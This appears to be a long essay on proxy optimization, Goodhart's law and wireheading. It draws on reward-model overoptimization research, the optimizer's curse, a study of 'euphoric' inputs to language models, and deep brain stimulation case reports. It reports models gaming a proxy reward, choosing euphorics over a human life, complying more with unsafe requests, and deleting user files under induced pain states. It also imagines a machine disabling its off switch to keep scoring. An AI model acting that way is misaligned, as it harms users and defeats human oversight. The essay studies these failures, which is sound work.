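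Selection can fail when errors depend on true value, even if that dependence makes the proxy more accurate. Suppose that true values are normal, that errors are normal with twice the spread, and that errors occur only for options whose value is within one standard deviation of average. The proxy is then exactly right about all the best options, but a very high score is still far more likely to come from an ordinary option with a big error than from an exceptional one. However strong the selection, the expected value of the chosen option never rises more than one standard deviation above average.

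Kwa and colleagues also examined a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's behavior departs from that of a reference model. When the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. A model could behave normally 99.9 percent of the time and the rest of the time produce an output that the proxy mistakenly scores at a million. Its average score would rise by about a thousand, while its behavior and its true quality would barely change. This result holds even if the proxy's error isn't independent of true quality. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for it, because the model ends up no better than the reference model but not necessarily worse.

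To see whether real errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of samples and also searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors were too. That is decent evidence against this failure in those two models, but a tail consists of the rarest cases, and we can learn little about one-in-a-billion cases from 16,000 samples.

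Under other assumptions, optimizing a proxy can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimization doesn't advance the goal, from a strong one, in which it harms the goal. They proved that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the earlier paper's independence assumption, and their title adds a benign case in which optimization stays useful.

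Maier, Maier and David (2025) base a policy argument on these theorems in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Developers can't tell which case applies without knowing how the proxy's errors are distributed, and that requires an exact description of the goal. If they had one, they wouldn't need a proxy. Since developers can't tell in advance where the proxy will fail, Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. Their further claim that the harmful case is a plausible default is the weakest step, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and being unable to rule a case out doesn't make it typical. A limit could still be sensible if the harm would be severe and the limit would sacrifice little.

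The comparison of tails looks unfavorable for the stimulator. There is presumably a limit to how good an hour can feel, but a network that extrapolates linearly has no upper limit on its scores, so very high scores would have to be mostly error.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much data it would take to make a proxy safe. In the paper's model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, and the agent, which knows its environment, chooses the plan that scores best.

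In the model, an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V†, set somewhere between the value of acting at random and the value of competently pursuing a random objective. A humanoid robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Incompetence is therefore fairly safe in the model, and the danger comes from a competent agent with a bad objective.

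To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's true preferences:

(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the true value when an agent maximizes the best objective that anyone could choose without information. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the probabilities shown. The symbol p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. A small p makes the requirement large because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

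For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Ten thousand ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 contain at most 35,000 bits, so the company would need at least about 670 million ratings.

The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the objective never changes, the agent is very capable, and what the agent can achieve is unrelated to what the designer wants. Most importantly, it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes come in clusters, and all outcomes in a cluster have the same value. They argue that this hardly helps, assuming that a whole cluster is about as hard to reach as any one outcome in it. That assumption seems doubtful, because a broad cluster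 such as "everyone is comfortable and can stop whenever they like" might be attainable nearly everywhere. Then p would be close to 1, and the minimum would fall to a few bits.

The theorem adds little if the machine can only turn a dial, because there are few outcomes and neighboring settings have similar effects. It matters more for a machine that can rewire brains in countless ways.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information a designer can supply, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting blindly. This matches Garrabrant's disc, where heavy selection lost the gain that light selection had produced.

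### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

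The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they found that the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling means generating n responses and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

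Simple noise can't explain the fall. If the gold score were normally distributed and the errors were normal and independent of it, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

More data helped, which supports the optimist. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, but above that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The comparisons had to be new, since training on the same ones four times made no difference.

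Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but with diminishing gains.

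Aouad and colleagues have since measured how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached before overoptimization set in. With their smallest proxies, a curve in √(log M) explained 99 percent of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained 57 percent. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of KL divergence grows roughly as log M, so increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would roughly double it.

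A proxy can also fail long before any extreme. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent, with the KL divergence still below 0.01. By the end, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and it had corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. This looks more like a proxy that was poor from the start than a good one pushed too far.

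### Which part of happiness to extend

This section has so far treated the goal as a single quantity that the proxy mismeasures. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander argues that words like "happiness" don't refer to a single quantity. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from worst to best possible, but Latin American countries do when researchers ask about positive emotion. African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives, and Australia does well on avoiding depression.

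Alexander doesn't conclude that happiness is meaningless, since everybody agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. He thinks we learn the word from cases like this, in which one person is happier by every measure. Two people can learn slightly different concepts from the same cases and agree almost every time. They discover the difference only when someone asks whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

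He compares this to the trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. He argues that moral theories diverge in the same way. They agree about theft and charity, but utilitarianism taken far enough would require us to fill the universe with rats on heroin.

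This problem would remain even if we knew exactly how much pleasure, meaning and satisfaction a person would have at setting 10. We would still have to decide which of these the volunteers' word "good" should extend to, and the volunteers weren't trying to settle that when they rated setting 1.

In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey objects that the parts of happiness may not be positively correlated even in ordinary life. He quotes a chief executive who finds his work crushing but full of purpose, and a veteran who loved the war he also hated. Such cases suggest that meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated, while others suggest no correlation. Since nobody can survey all the ways to live, Guzey thinks people will pick the examples that fit their story, and that Alexander's argument is no better than its opposite.

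Guzey is right that Alexander offers little evidence for the correlation between pleasure and meaning, but the objection only partly helps an optimist. If the two already diverge in ordinary life, maximizing pleasure might reduce meaning sooner. On the other hand, varied lives would let a learner see which one people care about, because the two would no longer move together. The stimulator trial lacks that variety. Increasing the stimulation changes pleasure, relief and excitement all at once, so it is hard to tell from the ratings which of them the volunteers valued.

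### Goods that the proxy leaves out

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks what happens to whatever a proxy doesn't measure. In his example, the true value of a world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6. A machine that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, its value has fallen from 6 to 4.25.

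This follows from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved in 2020 that fully optimizing such a proxy drives every unmeasured good to its lowest possible level. As long as any resources still go to beauty, the machine can increase happiness a little by redirecting them. The proof assumes that producing more of any good always uses resources, so it doesn't cover cases where beauty makes people happier without using more resources.

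Losing all the beauty doesn't always make the world worse. If the world had started with 2 of each, its value would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore adds a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some unmeasured good is above its minimum today, and that any world in which that good fell to its minimum would be worse than the present one. If this holds, optimizing the proxy must eventually do harm. Neth admits that "eventually" is a weakness, because the theorem doesn't show how long this takes.

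Actual Balance is plausible for wireheading, unless one is a hedonist. A man who spends every waking hour at setting 10 has no time for his friends or work, and most people would say he had lost something that more pleasure couldn't replace.

One of Neth's remedies is to keep optimizing a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. He thinks this could work in public policy. This remedy requires someone who can tell that things are getting worse and who is still able to stop.

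### Possible failure and probable failure

An optimist could accept all of these theorems without worrying, because they show only that proxies fail under certain conditions. They don't give the probability that the stimulator's learned reward meets those conditions. Some patterns do hold far outside the data, as Kepler's law did for the distant planets.

Kwa and colleagues note that the useless policies they describe are only one family among many with high scores, and that training might well find better ones. A reward with an upper limit would rule the failure out. But they think the failure is likely in some common setups, such as training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level. The experiments on language models come closer to showing how often overoptimization happens, and it appears in most of them. However, researchers chose those setups to study overoptimization, so the results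 aren't a fair sample of proxies in general.

The objection is correct, so these theorems don't prove that setting 10 would be bad. But it doesn't make the mild data more reassuring. Suppose that benefit breaks down at some unknown setting, which before the trial is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. The chance of a break below 10 is then 50 percent. Good results up to setting 2 rule out a break below 2 and lower the chance to 8 in 18, or 44 percent. The first few hundred volunteers would provide nearly all of that reduction. Testing ten million more at the same settings would still leave the chance at 44 percent, because ratings below 2 would be the same whether the break came before or after 10.

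That figure applies to a setting someone chooses in advance. A machine that searches thousands of options for the highest score tends to find the ones whose scores are most overestimated, so the option it picks can be considerably more likely to fail. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse.

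## Why an optimizer picks options that nobody has tested

A setting picked at random on the stimulator's dial would be above 2 about four times in five. A machine that maximizes the learned reward will pick 10 every time. The volunteers' ratings rose with the setting, and a typical network continues that rise in a straight line, so the learned reward is highest at the top of the dial.

With more dials, the optimizer is more likely to pick an untested setting. Suppose a stimulator has five dials, for current, pulse rate, pulse width, hours per day and number of electrodes, and volunteers have tried only the bottom fifth of each. If the learned reward is a linear function of all five, it is highest with every dial at its top or bottom. The best setting is then inside the tested range only if turning up each of the five dials lowers the reward. Even if each dial were independently as likely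 to lower the reward as to raise it, the chance of that would be 1 in 32.

A search can end within the tested range. If the ratings had peaked at 1.2 and fallen again by 2, a curve fitted to them would also have peaked near 1.2, and the mild data would have kept the machine near that setting. But this trial stopped while the ratings were still rising, as can easily happen when experimenters set the upper limit for safety.

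Better results at mild settings also make the machine more likely to choose an extreme one. Suppose it loses 0.2 points for each step up the dial, to account for electricity and wear. With the slope of 0.93 from the earlier example, it still chooses 10. If the volunteers had been lukewarm and the slope had been 0.1, it would have left the dial at 0. So the same enthusiastic ratings that reassure an optimist about setting 10 also lead the machine to choose it.

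Duration works the same way if the score adds up predicted ratings hour by hour. Every extra hour at setting 10 adds about 9 points, so the machine scores higher by continuing for as long as it can and by stopping anyone from interfering. If a person in this state had a 10 percent chance each year of switching the machine off, they would spend ten years in it on average, and disabling the switch could extend that to fifty.

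### Variables that the score leaves out

Quantities that the score ignores can go to extremes too. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

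The qualifier "often" is needed because a variable with no connection to the score could stay where it was. But most things people care about compete with the score for time or resources, as beauty did in Neth's example. If a sleeping person earns the stimulator's machine no points, the machine will cut sleep to the minimum needed to keep earning them.

Putting everything people care about into the score may not be enough to fix the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that catastrophic proxies can exist under some conditions even when an agent cares about all the same attributes as people do. It builds on the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), the source of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unmeasured goods. In one example, the possible worlds are the points between 0 and 1, and the proxy is highest exactly where the true value is lowest.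 Under weak optimization, the probabilities of the different worlds fluctuate. As optimization gets stronger, all the probability ends up on the worst world. The example proves only that such proxies are possible, but it also illustrates how little the results of a weak search can reveal about those of a strong one.

### The optimizer's curse

So far the search has followed a score that rises in some direction. The optimizer's curse can lead the search to untested options even when the score has no trend.

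*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest illustration. An analyst estimates the values of three options, each worth exactly 0, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but she picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. She should therefore expect the option she picks to be worth 0.85 less than she estimated.

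In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) say that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. This is because a clearly superior option tends to be chosen for its true value.

Now suppose the errors differ in size. A machine compares 50 tested options, whose estimated values have errors with a standard deviation of 1, with 50 untested options, whose errors have a standard deviation of 5. All 100 options are truly worth 0. On average, the best-looking tested option will appear to be worth about 2.2, and the best-looking untested one about 11. The machine will pick a tested option less than once in a million searches, because its estimates of the untested options are less accurate.

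The machine may pick an untested option even when the tested ones are better. If all 50 tested options were worth 5 and the untested ones were still worth 0, it would pick an untested option about 97 times in 100. Searching more untested options makes the problem worse, because the highest estimate would be about 16 among 1,000 of them and about 24 among a million.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is wrong for a single dial. Predictions for settings 9, 9.5 and 10 all come from the same line, so if one is far too high, the others probably are too, and searching among them adds little to the overestimate. The curse matters much more for a machine that could rewire a brain in a million different ways.

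The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the value one would have expected without it. Suppose true values are normally distributed around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate y has a normal error with standard deviation s. The corrected estimate is

m + (y − m) · τ² / (τ² + s²).

If m is 0 and τ is 1, this halves the estimates of tested options and divides those of untested options by 26. The best tested estimate falls from 2.2 to 1.1, and the best untested one from 11 to 0.4, so the machine now picks the tested option. When m, τ and s are all correct, the winner's value equals its corrected estimate on average, however many options the machine searched. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction like this, and the statistician notes in the post that the blogger's own article, published a year later, did too.

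The remedy is sound, but its result depends on the three numbers. If the machine wrongly assumes that its errors about untested options are no larger than its errors about tested ones, it will cut the 11 only to about 5.6 and still pick that option. The machine can't get the right value of s for setting 10 from ratings below setting 2, because the error at setting 10 depends on how the curve continues above setting 2. Those ratings are also a poor guide to m. If the machine takes m from the volunteers' pleasant hours, it will shrink its estimate for setting 10 toward "pleasant", which is too high if extreme settings usually do harm.

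### Euphorics

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports an experiment on what happens when a search optimizes hard for a language model's measured preferences. The paper is about functional wellbeing, meaning behavior that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. It doesn't establish that any model feels anything, and the researchers say today's systems are not necessarily conscious. In the experiment, the language model takes the place of the volunteers, and the researchers' search algorithm takes the place of the machine that controls the dial.

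Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how the researchers measured models' preferences. They placed two transcripts in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both conversations, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad", allowing only A or B as an answer. They tested 56 models this way, using images and audio clips as well as conversations. They fitted a utility function to each model's answers, giving each option a number so that the model usually chooses the option with the higher number. This function corresponds to a learned reward, except that the choices came from a language model instead of people.

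They then searched for inputs that a model would prefer as strongly as possible, and called them euphorics. Some were text, which they optimized by reinforcement learning. Others were images or soft prompts. Soft prompts are strings of numbers that go into a model in place of words and needn't correspond to any text.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the paper, gives the figures for images. The search started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps. For one model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the score started around −2, passed the best natural image's score at about step 75, and settled near 4.5. The search therefore spent about 85 percent of its steps above that image's score. The finished pictures still look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiling families and a Buddha in a garden.

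Although the researchers had optimized only the forced choices, the models' average rating of their own happiness also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the tone of their open-ended writing became more positive, by 0.48 on the study's scale. Their scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions didn't fall meaningfully.

Models made strange choices at the extreme. When they ranked images together with 644 written descriptions, they placed the euphoric images above 97 to 100 percent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". One euphoric text describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The Center for AI Safety reports that, in contrived settings, models chose euphoric text over saving a human life.

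The researchers also saw signs that they compared to addiction. In one test, a model chose among four unlabeled options for 100 rounds. One option led to euphoric images, and the others led to pleasant natural images, unpleasant natural images, or images optimized to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Three models picked the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, also reported that models promised more exposure became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. According to the walkthrough, unsafe compliance usually rose by no more than 10 percentage points, and in most cases by less than 5.

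This study offers some support for optimism. Happiness ratings rose and the writing became more positive in tone, which one might not expect if the search had merely exploited a flaw in the preference measure. This suggests that the measures share something and that the search affected it. But a euphoric image made for one model had little or no effect on another. This result is consistent with the search having found a quirk of one network, but also with each network reaching a common internal state by a different route.

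The ranking of ordinary options gave little indication of which options would score highest. Most of the measured preferences were unremarkable. Models liked creative work and gratitude, and disliked abuse and tedious tasks. Few people who read that list would have guessed that the same measure would rank a square of static above a cure for cancer. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter similarly warns that blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to give people outcomes they want.

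### What the preference scores measure

Williams is the study's most careful critic, but he isn't hostile, since he held a summer fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He asks whether language models have functional valence, meaning states that play the role pleasantness and unpleasantness play in animals, whether or not anything feels them. He grants that the models have internal states that vary in sign and strength and respond to events in a fairly orderly way. But preferences, judgments about what is valuable, and playing a character would also meet those conditions. The question "which made you more happy?" presupposes that a model can be happy, and may lead it to act as if it were.

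Williams also doubts the comparison with drugs. Someone with a headache takes a painkiller to change the feeling, whatever is causing it. The four-option test offered images, not direct control over internal states, so he thinks euphorics are "more like superstimuli", exaggerated versions of things that already attract. He proposes giving a model buttons that directly raise or lower the internal activity in question, and seeing whether it keeps pressing the one that raises it. The distinction also matters for the comparison with wireheading, because a euphoric image reaches the network through its normal input, as a beautiful view reaches a person, whereas an electrode bypasses the senses. Soft prompts are closer to an electrode, but they are still inputs.

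The measures also agree only moderately. Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between a model's forced choices and its ratings of its own happiness across 42 models. Agreement is higher in larger models.

Experiments on pain-like states give more direct evidence about the gap between mild and extreme states. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to pain. Conversations that increased this activity never led a model to choose an option that harmed the user. When researchers added the pattern artificially, models chose the harmful option in 25 to 75 percent of trials. Anyone extrapolating from natural conversations alone, however many they had, would have predicted a rate near zero.

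Part of such a jump can come from the way researchers pose the choice. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that one model under an artificial pain pattern deleted a user's files in 67.3 percent of trials when the button offering relief came first in the description, and in 9.4 percent when it came second. Without the pattern, the model never deleted the files in either order. Much of the effect was therefore a drift toward whichever option came first, but not all of it. In another test, where the harmless alternative was turning on a desk lamp, the deletion rate was 83.4 percent under the pain pattern and 15.8 percent under a sadness pattern. Forced-choice studies need to vary the order of the options to check for this drift.

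Despite these criticisms, an algorithm that optimized a score fitted to ordinary options did find inputs that scored far above all of them, whatever the score was measuring. But the criticisms rule out using the study as evidence about how good or bad an extreme state would feel.

### Would a capable system know better?

The natural objection is that a capable machine would treat a prediction extrapolated in a straight line from 2 to 10 as unreliable, and would hold back.

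A model might well be able to detect its own uncertainty. Jhaveri and colleagues cite research finding that larger language models are, overall, well calibrated about which questions they can answer. But they also cite work that explains why models still make things up, which is that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that estimates its chance of being right at only 10 percent, and is correct about that, still gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would lose 0.8 points on average, and training on that scoring would lead a model with the same estimate to leave a blank.

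The stimulator's machine is in the same position. Its instructions are to maximize the learned reward, and it can calculate exactly what reward the network outputs at setting 10. Its uncertainty is about how the person will feel, which isn't what it is maximizing. It could therefore turn the dial to 10 even if it could accurately describe the dangers of extrapolation.

Suppose instead that its designers have somehow given it the right goal, so that it maximizes its best estimate of the true benefit. It may still choose a risky setting, even when it accounts for uncertainty. Say it estimates that setting 10 is equally likely to be worth +40 or −20, while setting 2 is certain to be worth +2. The expected benefit of setting 10 is +10, so the machine will choose it, even though its own estimate includes a 50% chance of making someone miserable.

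This version of the objection has some force, however, because a machine with the right goal would test setting 10 first. If it can try that setting for an hour and go back to 2 when the result is bad, its expected benefit rises to about 21, the average of 40 and 2. Robbie asks Harriet about the hotel for much the same reason. The advantage disappears if nobody can reverse the effects, or if an hour at setting 10 is a poor guide to a year of it.

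Designers can also make a system penalize uncertainty, as existing conservative methods do. That caution comes from the design, and a more intelligent system without that design wouldn't necessarily acquire it. Good calibration on ordinary questions wouldn't guarantee good calibration about setting 10 either, because the record of accurate confidence comes from the tested range too.

### Systems that do not maximize a single score

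Much of this argument assumes a machine that searches for the highest value of one number, but many systems don't work like that. A program trained to copy good clinicians would mostly choose the settings they choose, which are almost by definition inside the tested range.

A language model may not be maximizing anything. Williams points out that a utility function can summarize a system's choices without causing them, just as an economist can describe a shopper's habits with a formula the shopper has never used. In their review, Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence of substantial incoherence even in capable models. The drift toward extremes should be weaker in such systems, which is a good reason not to apply the stimulator argument to every AI product. That reason may not last, because Jhaveri and colleagues also report that larger models have more consistent preferences and that reasoning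 reduces the incoherence.

A system can also use several scores and accept only options that do well on all of them. This helps when at least one score falls as the others approach the extreme. Adding scores for self-reported happiness, tone of writing and general ability wouldn't have stopped the search for euphorics, since two of those rose and the third held steady. A check on unsafe compliance might have stopped it if someone had thought to include one.

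The search may also come from outside the system. In the euphorics study, the researchers' algorithm found the extreme images, and the language models weren't looking for them. A company that tests thousands of variants of a stimulator program and keeps whichever one customers rate highest is also running a search, even if each program is simple and has no goals.

Even a weak tendency to pick an irreversible option can be enough to bring it about. A system that picks its actions loosely, with a 1 percent chance each day of putting someone into a permanent state, has about a 97 percent chance of doing so within a year.

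## Intensity: what happens when induced pleasure is turned up

A machine that maximizes a learned reward tends to push its settings to the limit. Deep brain stimulation provides some evidence about less extreme settings. A surgeon places thin electrodes in the brain and runs wires to a battery under the skin near the collarbone, and doctors then adjust the current from outside the body. They usually do this to treat Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or depression. Some patients have become very happy during treatment, and a few have rated how they felt as the current rose.

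### Settings, feelings and ratings

Intensity can refer to the device's settings or to the strength of the feeling. The settings include voltage or current, pulse length and frequency, and which of the electrode's metal contacts are on. Only the patient directly experiences how strong the feeling is, so researchers infer it from ratings and behavior.

A higher voltage doesn't always produce a stronger feeling. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes the first patient the neurologist Helen Mayberg treated for depression with deep brain stimulation. At the lowest contact on the electrode, 9 volts did nothing. At the next contact, half a millimeter higher, 6 volts gave the woman a sudden sense of great calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring.

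*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a more dramatic case, recorded on video, of a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Raising an electrode contact on the right side of his brain to 3.5 volts changed his mood very little. When the doctors added a contact on the left at 2.5 volts, he immediately became ecstatic. He paced the room, squatted in a corner, grabbed an examiner's leg, and swung his arms as if conducting an orchestra. Earlier research had linked such episodes particularly to settings above 3 volts.

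His ratings were also an inconsistent measure of how he felt. When the left contact was turned on, his score fell from 43 to −4 on a questionnaire where higher scores mean worse mood, but his excitement rating rose only from 3 or 4 out of 10 to 5. In an earlier episode, he had been unable to stop laughing but denied feeling euphoric.

Two people can also rate the same stimulus differently if one of them has experienced a wider range of intensities, for example through childbirth (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015, *Pleasure systems in the brain*). A volunteer who rates an hour at setting 2 as 9 out of 10 may mean only that it was close to the best thing she had ever felt. A machine that learned from her ratings would have little room on the scale for anything stronger.

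### From 1 volt to 5

Perhaps the clearest record of pleasure rising with voltage comes from a hospital in Tübingen, Germany. The patient, a 33-year-old man with severe OCD and an anxiety disorder, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a small structure in the brain's reward system. According to Nautilus, when he came in for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each one. Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012.

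The table compares his answers with the predictions of straight lines drawn through his ratings at 1 and 2 volts.

| Volts | Happiness, predicted | Happiness, reported | Anxiety, predicted | Anxiety, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (used for the line) | about 2 | (used for the line) | 8 |
| 2 | (used for the line) | 3 | (used for the line) | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | roughly normal | 4 | roughly normal |
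| 4 | 5 | 10 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 6 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 0 | 7 |

The lines predicted too little improvement at 4 volts and far too much at 5. The low settings suggested a modest improvement at 4 volts, but the man smiled hugely and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control, and his anxiety was nearly as bad as it had been at 1 volt.

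Including the result at 4 volts would have made the forecast for 5 volts worse. A line through the ratings at 1, 2 and 4 volts predicts happiness above 12 and anxiety below zero at 5 volts, both off the scale. A machine that had learned from those three settings would have raised the voltage directly to 5 or higher.

A machine trained only on the happiness ratings might not have detected the problem even after trying 5 volts. Happiness had already reached the top of its scale at 4 volts, so the rating couldn't go higher, and "fantastic" doesn't suggest that it fell. The question about anxiety revealed the problem. Synofzik asked it because anxiety was one of the man's symptoms, but a company selling pleasure might not think to ask.

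One patient is enough to show that the next step can feel worse even when every earlier step felt better. His case doesn't show how often such reversals happen or at what voltage to expect them. He also started out very anxious, and a healthy volunteer might respond differently. The voltage went up in steps, so the order of the settings may matter too. Beydler, Katzell and colleagues (2023), in *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, warn that one setting can influence the effects of the next to an unknown degree. A reaction lasting minutes also doesn't show how he would have felt after a week, when both the happiness at 4 volts and the anxiety at 5 might have faded.

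Other patients have had similar reversals, though. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, a review, describes a three-patient study in which 1 or 2 volts improved symptoms at every target tested. High voltages that reached one of those targets, a small region called the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, increased anxiety, tension and discomfort. *Functional Circuitry Effect of Ventral Tegmental Area Deep Brain Stimulation* cites cluster headache patients who had a racing heart, raised blood pressure and feelings of panic at higher voltages. The headache patients were seeking pain relief, so their reactions are evidence that the effects of current can reverse as it increases, but not necessarily that pleasure does.

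A group average can hide this kind of turning point. If one more volt makes nine patients 1 point happier and a tenth 9 points less happy, the average stays the same and the benefit appears to have leveled off.

The Tübingen case also supports one of the optimist's claims. The change at 5 volts was easy to detect and quick to undo, and testing one step at a time revealed it before the patient was left at that setting long term. Synofzik and the patient settled on 3 volts, where both ratings were close to normal and the battery would last longer.

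The next day the man asked for a higher voltage, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that good events should still be able to feel good and that a state of permanent rapture might not be healthy. The man accepted this, went home at 3 volts, and after a while stopped coming to his checkups. So nobody learned what weeks at 4 volts would have done to him. (How much weight to give a request from someone already under stimulation is a separate problem, and it matters most when the state is permanent.)

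### Too much of a good mood

Hypomania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy that is less severe than mania. People with hypomania talk more, sleep less, and may become reckless or overfamiliar. It is probably the closest thing to strong induced pleasure that doctors see regularly.

For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) interviewed 18 patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Seven had gone through hypomanic phases of about two days after doctors changed the stimulation settings, usually by raising the voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed these phases and wished they had lasted longer, though two found their energy and high spirits a bit "too much".

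Seven out of 18 is 39 percent, but that isn't a reliable rate, because de Haan and colleagues deliberately chose patients with varied experiences. In *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder*, a study of ten patients on 4 to 6 volts, two became hypomanic while doctors were adjusting their devices. Their symptoms disappeared as soon as the doctors reduced or stopped the current. Coutinho and colleagues put the rate of elevated mood at 4 to 15 percent among Parkinson's patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement.

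Newer work hasn't changed this picture much. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a 2026 systematic review, lists three studies of accumbens stimulation for addiction in which doctors adjusted a patient's settings because of hypomania. The voltages were 3.5 or 4.5 V. Some of the reports may describe the same patient.

Hypomania is a different kind of turning point from the one in Tübingen. For most of the patients in the interviews, the pleasure itself hadn't become unpleasant, but their judgment and the way they treat other people can get worse. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) describes a 72-year-old man who became hypomanic and bought a car, although physical disability had made it impossible for him to drive for years. A 45-year-old with no criminal record broke into a parked car on a crowded street and couldn't explain why.

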